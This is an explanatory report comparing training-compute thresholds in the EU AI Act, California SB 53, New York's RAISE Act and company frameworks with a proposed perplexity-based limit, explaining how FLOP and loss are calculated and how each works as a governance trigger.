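# Perplexity thresholds and compute thresholds as triggers for AI governance

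## What the two measures are and what a trigger does

A governance trigger is a measured value at which an AI developer takes on a duty or must stop. Danger is hard to measure, so rule-makers look for a quantity that developers can count and that tends to rise with danger. Laws have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity expresses how well a model predicts text. Comparing the two measures requires knowing how developers build a language model and at what stage each number arises.

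### How a developer makes a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text often shorter than a word. Each developer chooses how to split text into tokens, so the same sentence may be ten tokens in one system and thirteen in another. The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far.

*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes pretraining, the first stage of training. The developer starts with random values for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The model predicts each next token of a text, a formula scores how far the predictions were from the actual text, and the training program changes the parameters to make the actual text slightly more likely. Repeating these steps a very large number of times produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but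 rather poor at following instructions. It may respond to a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common in its data.

All training after that point is post-training. In one part, imitation, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers. In another, reinforcement learning (RL), the developer rewards the model for outputs that score well on a task, such as a program that passes its tests. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says that, roughly, pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives RL a larger part. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that RL teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other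 things. How much ability comes from each stage matters here because perplexity describes only the base model, before post-training.

### Training compute

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each one is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training a large model takes so many that people write the total as a power of ten; 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros.

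One way to calculate the total is to multiply the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they actually reach, and the running time. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 percent of that rate for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The other way is to use the size of the model and its training data. For the usual designs, pretraining takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Neither calculation requires running the finished model. RL needs a separate count because the model generates many attempts at each task before it learns from them.

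Compute does not translate into ability at a fixed rate. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, stated in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, in many cases far less, and that these included models that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reported that the remark surprised the industry. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, makes strong models possible with modest compute. Better designs, data and training methods raise it.

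Effective compute is an attempt to combine training compute and the efficiency of the training method in one number. Suppose a new method needs 10^25 FLOP to match the performance that last year's method reached with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP using the new method has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, with last year's method as the baseline. Effective compute is more informative about the model than raw compute, but it depends on the choice of baseline and an estimate of the efficiency gain, whereas raw compute is just a count of operations.

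### Loss and perplexity

The procedure for measuring prediction is short. Take a test text, look up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. The average is the loss, which many authors also call log-perplexity or cross-entropy. In symbols, for a text of T tokens:

L = −(1/T) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T]

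perplexity = e^L

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token it had to predict, and so on. Lower is better for both quantities.

Raschka's example sentence is "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model is given "I" and must predict the other three words, each of which is one token. It gives "really" a probability of 1/2, "like" 1/4 and "chocolate" 1/8. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. The loss is their average, 1.39, and the perplexity is e^1.39, which is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens.

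Greene uses base-2 logarithms, which express the loss in bits. The same three probabilities then give losses of 1, 2 and 3 bits, which average 2 bits, and the perplexity is again 2² = 4. The base changes the loss but not the perplexity, so anyone who writes a limit as a loss has to specify the base.

A program that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits, because likely tokens need only short codes. Greene used the predictions of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, to compress a megabyte of news articles from 2026. The resulting file was about a fifth the size of the one from gzip, a standard compression program. This comparison excludes the model itself, which is thousands of times larger than the articles. Pachocki's case for perplexity starts from this equivalence between prediction and compression. He describes pretraining as training a compressor and holds that other techniques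 mostly harness the resulting intelligence.

The test text should be held out, meaning kept out of the training data, because a model can predict a passage very well just by having memorized it. The choice of text also affects the number. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes how OpenAI measured 13 of its models on a fixed set of held-out material from its own codebase. The values are low because computer code is repetitive. The table converts several of them to perplexity, using the figures in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) and assuming that the logarithm is natural, which is how Raschka explains OpenAI's chart. The last column shows the probability that the model typically gave to the correct token, which is one divided by the perplexity.

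| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Level that recent models have passed | 0.80 | 2.23 | 45% |
| A more advanced OpenAI model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

From the model behind the original ChatGPT to one of OpenAI's strongest, perplexity fell by about half a token. Perplexity and loss are averages per token, so small differences compound over a passage. Over 1,000 tokens, a difference of 0.23 in loss means that the later model gives the actual text a probability roughly 10^100 times higher. A rule that limits loss would still need a test accurate to the second or third decimal place, because a measurement error of 0.02 would be almost a tenth of the 0.23 difference in the table.

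If a model assigns a probability of zero to even one token in the text, its loss is infinite, however good its other predictions are. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but may be arbitrarily capable. A high loss may therefore have a trivial cause, though a low loss is good evidence of predictive skill.

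### Why compute and loss move together

Researchers have found that loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. The usual form of this scaling law is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. The term A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from having too few parameters, and B/D^b the extra loss from too little text. The constants A, B, a and b come from fitting the formula to many training runs.

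The best-known fit is the one that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For the model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. If the developer spends ten times the compute and divides the increase evenly between parameters and text, the predicted loss falls to about 1.86. A tenfold increase in compute thus lowers the predicted loss by about 0.07. These predicted losses are not comparable with OpenAI's values, which come from different text and tokens. Greene's compression test shows a similar flattening. Going from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters saved 0.15 bits per byte of news text, and going on to 14 billion saved another 0.06.

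Compute is an input to training, while loss is a result of it. A developer knows the planned compute before a run begins because it follows from the choice of N and D. The developer can forecast the loss from smaller runs, but can measure it only once there is a model to test.

A better algorithm changes the constants in the scaling law, so loss falls while compute stays the same. More RL raises the developer's compute total but doesn't change the base model's loss, which is measured before RL begins. Either can make a model more capable while one of the two measures stays the same.

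### General ability on a single scale

Judging either measure requires an independent estimate of what models can do. The most common one in this debate is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI computes from scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests. Epoch AI uses a statistical model to give each AI model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best reproduce the scores. The index can therefore compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks, which matters because older benchmarks become too easy to distinguish between new models.

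The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162, with a 90 percent interval of about 159 to 166. Epoch AI finds that the leading score rose by about 6 points a year among ordinary models and has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024 among reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. At the faster pace, an uncertainty of three points equals about a quarter of a year of progress.

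Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news item, lists AECI values for seven Claude and OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. All seven are within two points of Epoch AI's figures, so the choice of index makes little difference, at least for these models.

A point on the ECI is not a fixed amount of ability. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 may not be the same increase as the step from 115 to 130 because the modeling assumptions set the intervals. More important for a trigger, the ECI measures general ability, not danger. Two models with the same score may differ in what they could contribute to a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and the score does not measure whether a model would refuse to help or how well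 its developer guards it. If a measure follows the ECI closely, that is therefore useful but indirect evidence that it would work as a trigger.

### Three jobs for a trigger

Rules put triggers to quite different uses, and a number that suits one of them may be useless for another.

Most compute thresholds in law determine which developers have duties. For example, a company whose model passes 10^25 FLOP under the European Union's AI Act takes on additional obligations but may continue development. Mistakes do fairly little harm, because a harmless model above the threshold leads to some unnecessary paperwork, and lawmakers can designate a dangerous model below it by other means. The most important requirement for this kind of threshold is that it use a figure a company knows early and cannot easily dispute.

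A trigger may instead require the developer to test the model for particular dangerous abilities, and what happens next depends on the results. Such a trigger should fire early and can tolerate false alarms, since a false alarm leads only to an extra round of testing. Missing a model that has these abilities is worse, because it then goes untested.

Pachocki's limits would stop development. Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) quotes the central passage, in which developers commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reaches a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the tools that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Stanciuc notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026) that Pachocki does not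 say where the first limit should be. A limit that is too strict delays valuable work for months, and one that is too loose lets through the model it was meant to stop. Every developer near the limit would also have a strong reason to make its number look better.

It would therefore be unfair to reject compute as too weak a basis for halting training if a law uses it only to pick out a dozen companies, and equally unfair to reject loss because a small firm could not easily report it. For any of the three jobs, the choice between compute and loss depends on how closely the measure tracks dangerous capability, how well an outsider can check it, and how it is affected as algorithms improve. The importance of each factor varies with the job. A law that selects developers can use a measure that tracks danger only loosely if it is easy to check, while a limit that halts a training program needs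 one that tracks danger closely and is easy to check.

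## Compute thresholds in laws and company frameworks

The compute thresholds that trigger extra duties for developers differ by a factor of ten between rules, and the American rules add a company-size test.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Training compute above which it applies | Further test of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, upper tier | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | 10^25 FLOP | None |
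| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 10^26 | Revenue of $500 million for the heavier duties |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the US House of Representatives | 10^26 | Duties vary with the developer's size |
| Anthropic's framework | Proposal by a company | 10^25 | AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research spending above $1 billion a year |

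### Where 10^26 came from

The US threshold of 10^26 operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. A company training a model with more compute than that had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, its protection of the model's parameters and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. The order also covered computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, which at full speed would reach 10^26 in about twelve days. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, one of the largest models of the time, at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the main threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators had already borrowed its threshold.

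Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the fullest early case for compute thresholds in a 2024 paper. They argued that compute correlates with capability and risk, that a developer can calculate it before training starts, and that outsiders can check it. Benchmark scores are available only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release. They wanted compute to serve as a first filter, determining who must notify a regulator and test a model. The test results would then determine what safeguards the model needs. They also expected regulators to revise the threshold and add other measures.

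The main early objection came the same year from Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. Small models were already outperforming much larger ones, and one of her examples was Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B from the year before. By the usual formula, Falcon 180B took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about five times as much as the 7 × 10^23 for Llama 3 8B. Hooker recommended thresholds that adjust as the field changes and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk.

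Developments since then mostly support Hooker on the facts. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that lawmakers were relying on pretraining scale just as companies turned to inference-time reasoning. He thought pretraining might stop producing gains. It did not, but reinforcement learning became a much larger source of ability, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 stayed below 10^26 operations. This weakens Heim and Koessler's filter, because a dangerous model below the threshold may never get the tests that would reveal the danger. It does not refute their position, since they never proposed treating a low count as proof of safety.

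### The European Union's two tiers

The AI Act divides general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, into two tiers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the law, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

The Commission's criteria for the lower tier are more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language or to turn text into images or video. Providers in this tier must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The compute figure is only indicative. A chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP is not in the tier, and an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is.

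The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold on other grounds. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. An open-source license removes some of the lower tier's duties but none of these.

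A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. Developers allocate chips well before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pretraining starts. A company that plans to use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP must therefore give notice before training begins. One that plans to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP must keep tracking its total, because the Commission counts any later work the provider does on the model as part of the same model's lifecycle. A round of reinforcement learning a year after release could take the total over the threshold. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method.

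The provider can contest the presumption with actual or forecast benchmark results showing that the model is not among the most advanced. It carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because classification depends on the model's capabilities, and safeguards are among the duties that follow from classification.

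The Commission reads "most advanced" as a level of ability that changes over time, so a model that was at the frontier when it was trained may be ordinary two years later. The compute threshold, by contrast, stays at 10^25 floating-point operations until the Commission changes it by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The Commission can use the same power to add benchmarks and other indicators.

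Providers have had these duties since August 2025, but they have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, by evaluating models, restricting access to them and imposing fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, 3 percent is €600 million, so an error in counting operations can be expensive.

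France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its compute threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' summary, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note also postponed work on the criteria for designating systemic-risk models, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the 10^25 threshold within months. The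 EU did amend the Act in 2026, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, describes that amendment as a response to practical problems such as missing technical standards.

If tens of models exceed a threshold that legislators meant for the few most advanced, the Commission can raise the threshold or spend its time on requests for exemption. Raising it would exclude any strong model trained efficiently enough to stay below the new threshold. Postponing the designation criteria makes this problem worse, because the Commission would use designation to cover such a model.

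### Counting operations from the model's design

The Commission accepts any method whose result the provider believes to be accurate within 30 percent, and its guidelines describe two. One starts from the model's design:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

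Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, shows the method at work. It has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, a design called mixture of experts. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. The active parameters are the ones that do the arithmetic, so the count is

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

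That is 30 percent of the European systemic-risk threshold and 3 percent of the American one. Mistakenly counting all trillion parameters would give 9.3 × 10^25 operations, which is 9.3 times the European threshold and 93 percent of the American one. The guidelines offer the short formula only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token, so the provider of a mixture-of-experts model has to count the operations each token requires.

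The formula also leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. This makes little difference for short texts but can matter for very long ones, including the long written reasoning that models produce during RL. The guidelines treat attention as negligible if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the number of input tokens, a condition that every modern language model meets. Kaplan and colleagues, who published the research behind the formula in 2020, instead applied this condition to the model's width, which is usually in the thousands. A provider that follows the guidelines' wording could therefore undercount the compute used to train on long texts.

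### Counting operations from the chips

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U the share of that speed the chips achieve. The annex to the guidelines applies the formula to an unnamed one-billion-parameter language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100. With a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilization of 50 percent, the result is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

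The estimate depends heavily on the assumed utilization, as a check against the other formula shows. By that formula, a model with one billion parameters would need about 108 trillion training tokens to reach 6.5 × 10^23 operations, three times the largest amount that the annex gives for any model. Either the chips achieved far less than half of their peak speed, or they spent much of their time on work that the short formula leaves out. The two methods probably disagree by a factor of several, while the permitted error is 30 percent. A developer can measure utilization from its own records, but an outsider usually has to guess it, and any error in the guess causes a proportional error in the compute estimate.

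The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Chips perform low-precision operations faster, so for the hardware count a provider has to use their peak speed at the precision it trained in. The provider can leave out operations that the chips repeat only to save memory, even though they take up chip time.

### What reinforcement learning, synthetic data and fine-tuning add

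Pretraining once accounted for nearly all of a model's training compute, so the choice of what else to count made little difference. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in December 2024 that its V3 model took 2.79 million chip-hours to train, including about 5,000 for post-training. The company later used around 147,000 more, or 5 percent of the original total, to turn V3 into the reasoning model R1, mostly through reinforcement learning.

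For a model like Kimi K2, generating a token during RL takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes about six more. If the model attempts a million tasks 64 times each, using 10,000 tokens per attempt, RL adds 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 5 to 6 percent of pretraining compute. At around 12 trillion tokens of attempts, RL would match the pretraining total and double the developer's official compute count.

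The table compares the Commission's guidelines with the definition in California's SB 53.

| Use of compute | EU guidelines, for the 10^25 threshold | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and RL by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded text | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Does not count | Not mentioned |
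| Training a larger model that then teaches this one | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training separate models that score outputs during RL | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | Does not count | Not mentioned |

Synthetic data is text that a model writes for use in training. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the Commission counts the compute for all 100. Generating the data can take more compute than training on it. Suppose a model with 32 billion active parameters writes 5 trillion tokens of private text, and the developer trains a model with 3 billion parameters on them. Writing the text takes 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP and the training takes 0.9 × 10^23 FLOP, so the small model's count would be 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP, more than three quarters of it from the data.

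In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. The compute used to train the stronger model does not count toward the small model's total. This favors distillation, because the small model may gain much of the stronger one's ability while its total includes little of the compute behind it. The rule has a practical reason, since a modest model could otherwise exceed 10^25 FLOP because of a single dataset.

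Leaving experiments out of the compute count may matter even more. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL use so much of it. A company may use a lot of compute to find a better training method, then need little to train the model itself. Under the European guidelines, the compute used to find the method does not count toward any model's total, although it helped make the model capable.

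Under a separate European rule, the Commission regards a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Kimi K2, a third is about 10^24 FLOP, equivalent to training on a further 5 trillion tokens. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. For a model of Kimi K2's size, the fallback threshold would be one-thirtieth of the normal one.

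Anyone who becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model takes on the upper tier's duties and must notify the Commission. But a company can change a model substantially without meeting the one-third criterion. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, another company could add 9 × 10^24 FLOP of RL, three times the compute used to pretrain Kimi K2, and stay below one third. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications meet the criterion today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

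### California and New York

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. According to AGORA's database copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much compute, so on a natural reading, a start-up that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model is not one.

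Developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model take on fairly light duties. When they release a frontier model, they must publish a short report on its intended uses, languages and restrictions. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours of any imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

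The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. California uses compute to identify the models it covers and revenue to identify the companies that can afford these duties. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. The framework has to describe the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that apply when a model reaches them, so the response to a dangerous model depends mostly on thresholds the company sets for itself. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and send the state a summary of the risks from using models inside the company, by default every three months.

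A company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model with more than 10^26 operations, but it must produce release reports only for its frontier models. If its most capable model is trained efficiently enough to stay below that threshold, the company can release it without the report that a larger, weaker model would require.

The number is written into the statute, so only the legislature can change it. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether someone other than the developer can verify the result. Its recommendations must also align with any federal definition, as far as that fits the law's purpose. Training compute does well on the first two points, while a capability score does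 badly on the first because it can't be measured until the model is finished.

According to a California State Assembly analysis, one version of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, set initial thresholds of 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million, and would have let a new Frontier Model Division set the compute threshold from 2027. It also covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, which is 30% of the initial compute threshold and close to the fraction that the European Commission later chose. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

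A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which many more companies can raise.

According to JD Supra, the original text of New York's RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models, and it expressly covered distilled models whose compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Hochul approved the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million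 for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The final RAISE Act follows California's law on which models it covers, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes. New York therefore dropped its explicit coverage of distilled models, one of the few American attempts to address small models that inherit ability from large ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law when it takes effect in January.

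The shared American definition simplifies compliance within the United States, but developers must still count compute separately for Europe. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with the EU Act and company policies up to June 2026, warns that such differences over definitions and scope look small but have often obstructed legislation.

### Federal bills and the proposal for 10^25

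A June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act in Congress also kept the 10^26 threshold. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft applied a minimum revenue test to every frontier developer, not only to the large ones. A company with a very large model and little revenue would have had no federal duties, whereas California imposes at least the basic ones. The draft allowed penalties of up to $1 million a day.

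The FRONTIER Act grew out of that effort. Jay Obernolte's office announced the bill, which has sponsors from both parties, on July 23 in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill sets tiered requirements based on the developer's size, including model cards and risk-management frameworks. Its text (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*) repeats much of California's wording and covers a developer as soon as it starts to train a frontier model. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

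Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a lower compute threshold. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with little revenue so far, which California's revenue test would not.

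The proposed duties go further than California's. Developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models. Anthropic also describes ways for a government agency or a court to block dangerous models, but doesn't choose one. The agency would review the criteria for coverage at least once a year. Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less compute over time, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

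Compute played a smaller part in Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, whose example thresholds were annual revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion. The company's later framework raised the revenue figure and used a compute threshold to identify the relevant companies among those large enough to qualify.

In October 2026 a draft bill from Anthropic leaked to the press. The head of the company's federal affairs team called it a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*,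 2026). He repeated the criticism on November 30. He put leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed cutoff, and warned that compliance costs would help the best-funded laboratories (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

Sacks is right that many companies can reach 10^25 FLOP. Used alone, that threshold would cover start-ups whose training runs cost less than an office building. But under Anthropic's framework, a start-up with $50 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending has no duties, however much compute it uses. His objection therefore applies mainly to companies that exceed the framework's financial limits, and they can afford a compliance team. His figure of 10^27 may well describe the largest models, but most of the recent Claude models used less than a tenth of that compute, so a cutoff near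 10^27 would miss some of the strongest models on the market.

Europe is debating whether to raise its 10^25 threshold, and the US is debating whether to lower its own to that level, for the same reason. As compute gets cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models exceed any fixed threshold, and as methods improve, a growing number of advanced models stay below it. Raising the threshold excludes more of the ordinary models but misses more of the advanced ones, and lowering it does the reverse. Anthropic's proposal includes a financial test that reduces the burden on small firms, so a low threshold is easier to defend there than in the EU Act. However, the test also exempts small firms that have dangerous models.

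### Company tests at multiples of effective compute

AI companies tried to account for gains in efficiency by using effective compute, which counts better methods as additional compute. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required new tests for dangerous capabilities every three months and each time effective compute grew fourfold, even in the middle of a training run. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind said in May 2024 that it aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

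These triggers required tests but did not by themselves stop development. The increase in effective compute that triggered a test determined how far a model could advance untested. Over a hundredfold increase, testing at every doubling gives six rounds of tests, testing at every fourfold increase gives three, and testing at every sixfold increase gives two. Anthropic also included a safety margin. It intended its tests to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase short of the dangerous level, so that a model that passed could grow fourfold before its next test without reaching that level.

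A company measures effective compute by comparing the new model with a curve that shows how performance rises with compute under the baseline method. Anthropic's policy gave loss on a test set as an example of a performance measure. Anthropic was therefore already using loss to decide when to test models, three years before Pachocki proposed it as a trigger for stopping.

A unit derived from pretraining loss does not measure the ability that RL adds, which is one reason for the fixed three-month intervals alongside the multiples. This became a serious weakness with models such as OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, which gained a great deal of ability from RL although their base models were not much better than earlier ones. Each company also chose its own baseline, so a fourfold increase at one was not comparable with a fourfold increase at another, and outsiders lacked the data to calculate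 either.

The companies gradually replaced the multiples with judgments about capability. In October 2024 Anthropic limited its fourfold rule to domains relevant to the risks and lengthened the interval for accumulated improvements to six months. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind promised regular testing, with alert levels low enough to give warning before the next round of tests. OpenAI's April 2025 revision covered any release that could plausibly reach one of its capability thresholds. In the third version of its framework, published in February 2026, Anthropic moved to periodic risk reports. Its proposal for legislation takes the same approach and would require a new system card, a public account of a model's abilities and risks, when a model is "materially more capable" than its predecessors.

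This wording covers gains from RL, distillation and better software, which may not be reflected in a count of operations. It also gives the developer more discretion. Two companies could release equally improved models and disagree about whether the improvement was material, and a regulator would have no agreed figure to settle the question.

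## Pachocki's proposal and the figures behind it

By 2026 the leading AI companies had mostly replaced numerical triggers with their own judgments about how capable a model was. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on November 22, 2026, Pachocki argues for returning to a number that developers can compare with each other, and he proposes loss. As a first step, he discloses OpenAI's own values since 2022. The disclosure lets competitors see where OpenAI stands, which he accepts because he considers shared safety measures urgent.

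### The argument from compression

Pachocki thinks the many techniques developers use mostly draw on abilities that the base model already has, though each may look like the source of a separate skill. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案* (2026), summarizes his recipe as building a large computer, pretraining a model on a great deal of data, and then using RL and similar methods to bring out its potential. If he is right, an advance in pretraining improves everything that comes after it, so a measure of pretraining captures much of AI progress.

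Computer code shows why a better text predictor should also be better at science or programming. Much of a program is easy to predict because brackets close and variable names recur, but some tokens are hard. When a test states what a function should return, for example, a model can usually give the right value a high probability only by working out what the function does. Pretraining raises the probability of such tokens along with all the others, so the model gets better at reasoning about programs even though nobody chose that as a goal.

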